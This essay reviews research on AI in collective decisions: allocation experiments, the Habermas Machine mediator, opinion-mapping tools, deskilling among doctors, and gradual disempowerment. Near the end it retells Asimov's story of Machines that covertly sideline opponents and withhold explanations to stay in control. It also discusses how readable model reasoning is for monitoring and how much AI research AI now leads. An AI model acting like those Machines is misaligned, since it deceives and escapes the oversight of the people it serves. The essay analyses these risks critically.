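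*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) goes further and opposes replacing elections with AI, however subtle the AI's model of what people want. Voters decide for themselves how to express their preferences, and every vote counts equally. A system that infers preferences from what people write would weight those preferences in ways that nobody could easily inspect or challenge. The DeepMind experiment partly avoids this objection because real people cast the final votes. But they could only choose between two finished rules and could not propose or amend one, so they had little of the collective autonomy that citizens have when they make laws. Koster and colleagues themselves reject "AI government" and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt any policy.

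### A common pool that can run out

In the first game, players received new coins every round whatever they did, but Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied a resource that people can exhaust, like a fishery (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). A pool starts with 200 units. Each round, an allocator gives units to four players, who return some and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 units or recover from zero.

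If the allocator hands out the whole pool each round, the pool stays the same size when players return about 71% (1/1.4) of what they receive. If they return only 60%, it shrinks by 16% a round and holds about 35 units after ten rounds. Each player would still earn more in the short run by returning nothing.

The human-designed rules mixed equal sharing with reward for past contributions. If R is the size of the pool and c_i is what player i returned in the previous round, player i receives

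w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i / Σ_j c_j.

Setting w to 1 divides the pool equally, setting it to 0 divides it in proportion to what players returned, and 0.5 is an even mixture. Forty groups played up to 40 rounds under each setting. Equal sharing encouraged free riding, and only 5% of groups reached the end with all four players still receiving units. Proportional sharing sustained the pool in 60% of games, but never with all four players still receiving units, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never contribute again.

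This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the players' total earnings, not their votes. With 40 new groups of real people, total earnings were about 150% higher under the AI than under proportional sharing, the best of the three human rules. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The AI had a smaller advantage in keeping everyone in the game, with all four players lasting to the end in about 36% of its games, compared with 30% under the even mixture.

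The AI kept people contributing by adjusting its generosity to the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it gave more to players who had been returning units and cut off those who had not. It typically excluded a free rider for only one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that gave the player something to return. As the pool filled, the AI shared more equally. In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under a retrained version of the AI but fell under proportional sharing. This suggests that players didn't learn to defeat the AI with practice, at least over three games.

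### From the AI's policy to a readable rule

The allocator was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, so nobody could state its policy exactly. Koster and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would behave similarly. They had noticed that the AI shared more equally when the pool was fuller, so they let w in the earlier formula depend on the size of the pool. After trying many curves on virtual players, they chose

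w = (R/200)^22.

The rule rewards contributors until the pool is nearly full and then shares with everyone. With a full pool, w is 1 and each player receives 50 units. At 190 units, w is about 0.32, and a player who returned nothing in the previous round receives about 15 units. At 180 units that player receives about 4, and at 150 almost nothing. Once the more cooperative players have refilled the pool, the free rider receives a share again and has another chance to cooperate.

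In a new experiment with 40 groups for each method, groups earned more under both the simple rule and the AI than under proportional sharing. Earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the AI, but they were more equal under the simple rule. The researchers then retrained the AI on more data and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. Groups now earned somewhat more under the AI, but again less equally. Players said the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play under it again.

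The simple rule's popularity is harder to interpret than its earnings. Before playing, people under the simple rule read a description of how it worked. Those under the AI were told only that the manager was trying to help all players make as much money as possible, a message the researchers made "intentionally less informative". Players may have liked the simple rule itself, or they may have liked knowing what to expect. A clearer test would give half the groups under the simple rule the vague message instead of the description. Ratings of clarity also don't prove that players understood a rule. In the 2022 experiment, players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than equal sharing, which was the simplest rule.

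Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that people must choose between good results and understanding. The AI discovered a better way to share, and the researchers then found that a one-sentence rule provided most of its advantage. Players could use that rule without the AI, and a community could debate whether to make it stricter or more forgiving. Researchers have similarly tried to teach machine concepts to chess players.

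*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) offers some support from a more complicated setting, in which simulated people belong to several overlapping pools, and some people have many neighbours while others have few. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, and proportional sharing sustained it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned allocator raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers also derived a simpler rule that came close to these results. It protects people with few connections from poverty, rewards those in the middle for contributing and limits how much the best-connected accumulate. But the simulated people changed their behaviour according to a formula, so the study can't show whether real people would accept being treated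 differently because of their connections.

Not every policy will reduce to something this short. The pool experiment had four interchangeable players and a single resource, and the researchers guessed correctly which quantity mattered most. Britain's liver score combines 28 facts about patients and donors, and its consequences surprised people even though its formula was public.

### Strangers playing for small sums

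Players in the 2022 experiments earned at most £8 for a game of 20 to 30 minutes. Someone who would accept a harsh penalty for holding back a few coins might resist it if her rent were at stake. The players were also strangers who could not talk to each other, so they could not form parties, strike or agree on a plan to exploit the allocator.

This makes the human baseline weaker than it looks. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed how communities can manage shared resources by organising themselves, and in earlier experiments, groups cooperated more when they could communicate, exclude free riders or make contracts. Koster and colleagues left out these possibilities to find out what an allocator could achieve alone. Their AI therefore outperformed simple formulas, but it was not tested against a community such as a fishing village, whose members know one another and can meet to change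 the quotas.

Organised groups might also undermine a learned rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such a rule is not guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour, and that participants who know the system will learn from them may try to influence the final rule. For example, wealthy taxpayers could agree to work less during a trial so that the system learns to tax them lightly. Software could make such coordination easier. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that even a small share of simple artificial agents can change how people cooperate, and that companies or interest groups may operate many agents that act together.

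In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model edits rules for paying healthcare providers, and simulated providers look for ways to profit from them. Blocking one form of manipulation can push providers towards another, so the simulation tracks five forms at once. In the main comparison, the resulting rule stopped providers from manipulating billing codes without increasing rejections. Auditors must be able to inspect the rules, so the method excludes neural networks as the final decision-maker. This lets people read the rule directly instead of having to reconstruct it afterwards.

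### Simulated taxes and laws

Taxes involve many more people and a far wider choice of rules than a shared pot. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an earlier system, the AI Economist, that set taxes in a simulated world where workers gathered materials and built houses. The workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. The system settled on rates that few governments would consider, above 50% for every income group and up to 80% for people on lower incomes.

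Its objective was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, the same measure that *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses for a newer tax-setting method in that simulated world. Using this measure is a political choice, even though it looks neutral. Suppose one policy scores 0.5 for equality and 100 for productivity, and another scores 0.8 and 60. The first has the higher total, 50 to 48, but a parliament might reasonably prefer the second.

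Newer systems use language models to design the taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports greater equality without a substantial loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives its simulated citizens incomes and backgrounds based on census data, so researchers can examine a tax policy before anyone applies a similar algorithm to real people. These studies are useful for finding loopholes, but their results depend on how closely the simulated citizens resemble real ones. Koster and colleagues could check their virtual players against new groups of volunteers within hours, but a finance ministry would have to wait years to learn whether people worked less or moved abroad.

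In the experiments so far, humans set limits on the rules AI could design. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents share a simulated fishery, discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs, vote, and live under the laws they pass. Making their own laws raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage under fatal scarcity.

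## AI mediation of political disagreement

Unlike the players in DeepMind's sharing games, real communities have to draft, debate and amend their own rules, which can take a long time. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the United States spent 20 years consulting the public on new rules for allocating donor kidneys. They hope AI can speed up such consultations by drafting text that people on different sides can accept, with people still making the decision.

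### How the Habermas Machine works

The system they discuss is the Habermas Machine. DeepMind researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with 5,734 UK residents. Most worked in groups of about five and spent around 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The full procedure has six steps:

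1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
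6. Each participant privately criticises the chosen statement. The software writes revised versions, the participants rank those, and finally they say whether they prefer the revised statement or the first one.

The participants never talk to each other. The software deals with each of them separately, like a mediator who moves between two rooms.

The voting rule affects what counts as common ground. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't. Draft A would lower it immediately, draft B would try it in local elections first, and draft C would lower it in five years. The supporters rank the drafts A, B, C, and the opponents rank them B, C, A. The system uses the Schulze method, which picks any draft that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Draft A wins both of its head-to-head votes three to two, although the two opponents rank it last. If a first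 place earned two points and a second place one, B would win with seven points to A's six.

The researchers chose the Schulze method because it prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. That is a sensible technical reason, but the choice also partly determines how far a majority must compromise.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of comparisons. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher, but they still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative,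 but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional.

Participants preferred the statements revised after criticism to the originals about two thirds of the time, and a further experiment with 245 people confirmed that this wasn't just because they saw the revised versions last.

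The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become less divided. But people also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from a good summary, whether a person or an AI writes it.

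To see how the system treated minorities, the researchers used software that places each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Where members disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the group. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because the minority had more to criticise. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. The software measures which side a text leans towards, but not whether the text gives the minority's reasons.

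### A UK assembly and the question of bias

In April and May 2023, 200 people took part in an online citizens' assembly using the system. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation with experience of such assemblies, selected them to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Division fell about as much as in the earlier experiments.

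Separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and encouraging national pride also appeared to rise, but the evidence was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

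Four of these five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left. Many studies have found that language models lean the same way when they answer political questions, according to *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), a version of the paper mentioned earlier that opposes replacing elections with AI. The paper adds that nobody yet knows whether a model with this bias also slants its summaries of other people's views.

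Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that received statements favouring one side moved further towards that side, and found no reliable link. But the estimate was in that direction, so the test doesn't rule out a modest effect. Every group in the assembly used the system, so the results also don't show whether people would have changed their minds in the same way with a human mediator.

A model can also treat people unfairly without any political bias. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that the second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The paper reports no new experiment with the system.

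### Mapping opinions in Taiwan

Taiwan's consultation platform, vTaiwan, has used Pol.is, a tool that invites people to submit short opinions and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike and looks for opinions that have support in every group, rather than drafting a joint statement. In a consultation on Uber, for example, 90% of one group and 5% of another might want to ban the company, while 85% of the first group and 80% of the second agree that every driver needs insurance. Lawmakers could then see that the groups disagree about a ban, and that an insurance requirement would probably meet little opposition.

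The platform left policy decisions to people. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, writes that the platform helped officials make policy on ride-sharing and digital rights that had broad public support, largely because citizens had taken part. He doesn't say how closely the rules followed the opinions people agreed on, so it is hard to tell how much difference the consultation made. Organised interests can also gain more influence than other people in open online forums, for instance if a taxi company asks all its drivers to vote.

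Even a map of opinions involves choices about what counts as agreement. Remesh, a related tool that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, favours statements supported across groups. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second counts as better common ground because its lowest support in either party is 30% rather than 10%, although most people in both parties don't support it.

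### Informing a decision or binding people

The output of such a tool is advisory if the people entitled to decide are free to reject it, and binding if it takes effect without their agreement. The system's developers and its critics largely agree that only the advisory use is acceptable. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. Revel and Pénigaud want these tools to influence politics by "bending rather than binding".

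Revel and Pénigaud also consider why a more sophisticated system shouldn't replace voting, which is a crude way to find out what people want. They answer that no collective will exists independently of the method used to measure it. As the voting-age example shows, the same rankings can produce different winners depending on the counting method, which someone has to choose. People's preferences also depend on how and when they are asked. A person may vote differently in public than in secret, or change her mind after hearing an argument. If software predicts her answer instead of asking her, she loses a chance to make up her mind.

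A high accuracy rate can also hide errors that change the result. Suppose 1,000 residents support a proposal 520 to 480. Software predicts 97% of their views correctly, but the 30 people it gets wrong are all supporters who write in their second language. The proposal then loses 510 to 490. Remesh, which estimates the votes that participants didn't cast, reportedly gets 75 to 80% of them right. The Habermas Machine reduces this risk because people rank the final drafts themselves, but they see only drafts that have already won a predicted vote.

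Revel and Pénigaud add that a language model, unlike a politician, has no moral responsibility for misjudging what people want. Officials who use the model can still be responsible if they decide whether to follow each statement, but no official has judged a statement that becomes law automatically.

If a council always adopts the AI's text without debate, an officially advisory text is binding in practice, like SCHUFA's credit scores. A community could instead debate an AI-drafted rule, amend it and pass it by a vote. The vote would make the rule binding, but whoever wrote the question and chose the software would have influenced what people voted on. Letting participants put their own text on the ballot would limit that influence.

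Politicians and participants may both try to exploit the process. Revel and Pénigaud worry that leaders could use a summary of public opinion to justify what they already meant to do. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the system relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. Its revised statements gave minorities extra weight, so someone who knew this might exaggerate her objections to gain more influence.

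### Understanding opponents or avoiding them

Some critics reject agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Revel and Pénigaud object to the name "Habermas Machine" because Habermas was interested in how people change when they have to give each other reasons, and adding up private statements leaves out that exchange. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

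The evidence on whether participants understood their opponents better comes from their own reports. They often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. But after 60% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and after 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written, so they must have said both after at least 27% of rounds. Some of these people may have found better words for what they already thought, while others may have accepted wording vague enough to suit both sides.

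Agreement and understanding don't always go together. The views of people who saw only the mediator's statements converged, while those of people who read their opponents' own words did not. To test understanding directly, researchers could ask participants to write the best case for the other side before and after the process, and then ask their opponents whether they recognised that case as their own. They could run the same test on groups that talk face to face, since arguing in person doesn't guarantee understanding either.

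Avoiding an argument can cause problems if people must later act on what they agreed. Suppose all the residents of a town endorse the statement that new homes should suit its character, but some are thinking of terraced streets and others of three or four cottages. They discover that they never agreed when a developer applies to build 200 flats. An argument might have revealed this earlier, and so might the system's criticism round if somebody had asked how many homes the statement allowed. The problem could get worse with larger groups. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that a system that seeks approval from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. They suggest first finding common ground in small groups and then combining the groups' statements, which would let people inspect each stage.

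Avoiding an argument can also be a benefit. In a meeting, confident speakers may dominate and others may hide unpopular opinions, while private writing gives everyone a turn. Private writing may be enough if the group only has to agree on the wording of a document. But people who must carry out a policy together for years may need to trust each other, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether they can do so without having met. Revel and Pénigaud point out that members of citizens' assemblies, who may meet over several months, often form bonds and take shared responsibility for their proposals. This closeness can also make them conform.

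The two methods can be combined. People could write privately, receive a draft and use it to decide where to start arguing when they meet. This would fit the view in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. *Habermolt* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take up so much attention. Many more people could take part that way, but someone whose representative had agreed to a compromise would have to ask it why it had agreed and what the other side had said.

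## Human skill and understanding as delegation spreads

A person who sends an AI representative to one political debate saves an evening. If she sends it to every debate, she may lose the habit of arguing, and if her neighbours do the same, the town may have too few people who can disagree in public. Anyone who compares a single AI system with the human role it replaces will miss this kind of change, because they are treating people's skills as fixed.

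There is little evidence about how delegating social decisions to AI affects people's skill and understanding. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies of everyday reliance on chatbots record what people intend or report, not what they do when a decision matters. Hardly anyone has studied how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate. The best measurements are of much narrower skills.

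### Finding polyps with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors who regularly use such software perform without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

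Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial that used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

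With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Judged by the later period alone, the software appears to have raised detection by about three points. But detection with the software was about three points lower than the doctors' own earlier rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such software if using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations that served as the baseline.

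The study can't prove that the software caused the fall, because it compared two periods that differed in other ways. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect. Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that this increase might explain the result. It could also explain why detection stayed below its earlier level even with the software on. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually good results are often followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed,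 and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the rate after removal did not differ significantly from the original rate. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate stayed between 26.7%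 and 28.3% throughout.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% after adjustment. The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest loss of skill is possible, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. The Polish doctors were also still switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it, since it didn't improve their results even while it was on.

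### Go and chess players who improved

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's preferred move. They treated a smaller gap as a better decision.

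Go players' decisions had improved little for decades, then became markedly better after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves. Some of this progress may come from memorising the program's opening moves, which doesn't require understanding them. But a player can't memorise a whole game, and an opponent who leaves the familiar sequence soon tests whether she knows why it works.

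An experiment in chess tested understanding more directly. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, for patterns that guided its choices. They kept patterns that were missing from records of human games and that a second neural network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions built around these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was very small, and practice with such puzzles may account for part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that people can sometimes learn from a system that can't explain its choices in words, much as researchers recovered a readable rule from the AI in the sharing games.

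### Feedback, motive and practice

Go players improved for reasons that seldom apply in an office or clinic. After a game, a player can check every move against the program and see where she went wrong. She also has a strong motive to learn, because tournaments forbid computer help, so she loses if she hasn't understood. The ban also ensures that she keeps practising without assistance.

A doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no correction, because nobody knows it was there. When the software is on, it marks a spot while she is still looking, so she may never find out whether she would have noticed it herself. Lack of practice can't fully explain the Polish result, because almost half of the later examinations were unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment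 in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

Most delegated social decisions are more like colonoscopy than Go. A caseworker who approves an AI's recommendation to refuse a family a benefit rarely learns whether the family was entitled to it. Her managers may reward her for clearing files quickly, and she may never again decide a case without AI.

An agency could give caseworkers some of the practice they lose when software makes the decisions. Suppose the software decides 95% of cases correctly and caseworkers decide 88%. If the agency let staff settle 500 cases a year alone to keep in practice, it could expect 35 more mistakes than if the software had decided them. Staff could practise without those mistakes if they wrote down their own decision before seeing the software's, and discussed any differences before a decision took effect. This would take staff time,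 which the agency probably bought the software to save. Staff would also need to find out how disputed cases turned out, since otherwise they would only learn to imitate the software.

### Borrowed answers

Delegation can also keep people from acquiring understanding in the first place. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for the gap that opens when people use an answer before they know why it works. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995. Patients benefited greatly in the meantime, and Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because it lacked a theory. He worries because machine learning extends this practice to many other fields at once.

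If people don't know why an answer works, they can't easily predict when it will fail. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The software's reliable record on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness. Someone who wanted to cheat a benefits or insurance system could look for similar weaknesses.

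Debts become more dangerous when systems act on one another's results. Zittrain's example is a used biology book on Amazon. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's software set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, and the actual book did reach that price. Both rules were simple and made sense alone. If the rules were machine-learned, nobody could find the cause by multiplying two numbers. More systems also mean many more interactions to check, since ten can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting larger groups.

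A mistaken debt in one government database might lower a family's credit score. A landlord's software might then reject them, so they move to a district where another system predicts poor prospects. Each office could explain its own step, but nobody would be responsible for understanding the whole sequence.

Shared software creates a different problem, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five landlords independently misjudge applicants, each wrongly rejecting 20% of the good ones. The chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If all five then switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each landlord decides better, but one good applicant in ten can't rent from any of them.

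Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that the debt can pass from one generation of systems to the next. Developers train new models on records of human behaviour, which increasingly reflects advice from earlier models. If caseworkers have followed a program's recommendations for ten years, their decisions no longer provide an independent record of human judgement. A new model trained on those decisions will learn the old program's mistakes, and researchers who look for a human baseline to expose the mistakes may not find one. Removing AI-generated text and images from the training data wouldn't help, because people made these decisions. The two researchers present this as a risk to study and note that diverse models or users who distrust them could reduce it.

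Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" showing where institutions rely on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit widely used data and algorithms with universities, and researchers would first try to explain the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Low-stakes programs, such as one that invents pizza recipes, could be left unexplained. The proposal would work better for known high-stakes systems than for their interactions, since a debt that arises between two systems may not appear in either owner's records. It also needs researchers who want to do the work. Zittrain fears that funders and universities will come to prefer useful predictions to theories, while the companies that hold the data have little reason to publish either.

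### Correct decisions that nobody can defend

All these dangers would shrink if the systems made fewer mistakes. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) therefore imagines AI that performs every task perfectly once people tell it what to do. People would still need to choose the goals, give reasons for the results, challenge them, refuse or revise the arrangement, and take part in the practices where they learn to do these things. Yao calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution".

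Losing understanding differs from losing a skill. Most people can no longer calculate with logarithm tables, and they are no less free for it. By contrast, an agency might send every applicant a correct, clearly worded decision even if nobody there could explain why the underlying rule was written as it was. Its specialists might still be able to process claims by hand, and applicants might still have a formal right of appeal, but nobody would have enough experience of questioning the rule to notice that it serves the wrong purpose.

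Yao argues that people are less likely to notice their loss of skill and understanding when delegation succeeds. A well-written report used to be evidence that its author understood the problem, but now it may show only that she had access to good software. As long as the reports keep arriving, managers see no reason to stop delegating, and "each successful delegation can remove another occasion for learning how to govern delegation". This would explain how a series of reasonable steps could lead a community to an outcome it would never have chosen.

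The argument is conceptual, and Yao doesn't measure how often the problem it describes occurs. It also needs a comparison with the present, when many officials already apply rules they can't justify. Delegation might help if it freed them from routine files and gave them time to ask what the rules were for. But that depends on their employer keeping them on, and few governments buy software for that purpose. Yao accepts that AI can increase people's agency, for instance through tutoring and translation, and doesn't defend human involvement for its own sake.

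Sorota makes the stronger claim that people who let machines decide small matters will struggle to take back control of large ones. He compares them to Soviet citizens who, after decades of powerlessness, had trouble taking part in debate when Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more of it from 1985. But those citizens had lived under a state that punished dissent, which is very different from accepting a convenient recommendation. The comparison makes it plausible that disuse has lasting effects, but it doesn't show that convenience alone can cause them.

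### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" takes this development to its limit. Four giant computers, the Machines, manage the world economy, and war and hunger have ended. Then small errors appear. A factory produces too much steel, a canal falls behind schedule, and a few people lose their positions. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the Machines why, and they reply that no explanation can be given.

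The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the people who lost their positions belonged to a movement against the Machines. The Machines had anticipated that these people would disobey their instructions, and used the resulting errors to remove them from influence while doing as little harm as possible. The Machines' first duty is to protect humanity from harm, and they have concluded that humanity would be harmed if they lost control of the economy. They don't explain this because the explanation might also do harm.

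Byerley cannot check this, because a fault in the Machines, a benevolent sacrifice and a seizure of power would all have produced the same surplus steel and dismissals. Calvin's account depends on her confidence that the Machines still follow the rule their builders gave them. Nobody can inspect the design either, because engineers used one electronic brain to design a more complex one and repeated this ten times. The long peace is a good reason to trust the Machines, as Raz's account of authority allows. But the Machines now also decide what counts as harm to humanity, and no record of success can show that they decide this as people would wish.

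Developers have begun to use AI to build new AI systems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. The figure is better evidence of how quickly one company's practice is changing than of how much its staff still understand.

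Supervision depends partly on being able to follow what a system is doing. Developers read the intermediate reasoning a model produces during a task for signs of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* of September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Monitoring is still possible, and developers can also test what a model does. But if models take on more of the research while their reasoning becomes less readable, supervisors will have to check more work with less information.

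### When institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI system seeking it. They argue that institutions serve people now partly because of laws and elections, but also because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, emigrating, refusing orders or not buying.

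If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply than people, competition will push institutions to use them, because companies that keep slower human staff will lose business and states that refuse to automate will fall behind their rivals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put such competition among the five most severe AI risks for the next five years. A gradual loss of human agency was not among the five, though a five-year period is more likely to capture sudden harms than slow ones.

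As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 70 of them from wages, and spends 5 units on clinics. Closing the clinics would leave a tenth of workers too ill to work, so the government would lose 7 units of tax to save 5. If most of the revenue came from automated companies and only 10 units came from wages, it would lose 1 unit to save 5. A government that cares about its citizens or fears the next election would still keep the clinics, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

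Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, their influence over the other two can weaken as well. Companies that earn their money through AI can pay for lobbying, and a state that depends on their taxes has reason to listen. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, it may shape what voters ask for. Unlike Danaher's objection to algocracy, this argument would hold even if every decision came with a perfect explanation, because people could understand what was happening and still lack the means to stop it.

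One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that states already support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. But these people have relatives who work, most workers expect to grow old, and the groups are small enough for the rest to support. No modern state has yet had to decide how to treat a population whose labour is almost entirely unnecessary. Countries that live on oil come closest, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Some are harsh dictatorships, but Norway has remained a democracy with generous public services. It was already democratic when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on workers that helped to create them, but that they must exist before that dependence ends.

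Critics can also point out that people will own the AI systems, and that obedient systems would help users defend their interests. Ownership helps only as long as the state enforces it, and many people own very little. An obedient AI may still advise a manager to replace her staff because her rivals are doing so, although she and her rivals would all prefer that nobody did. Helping individuals doesn't solve that problem, but common rules might, and governments have adopted such rules before, for example to limit working hours. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will agree on rules while institutions still depend on people enough to listen to them.

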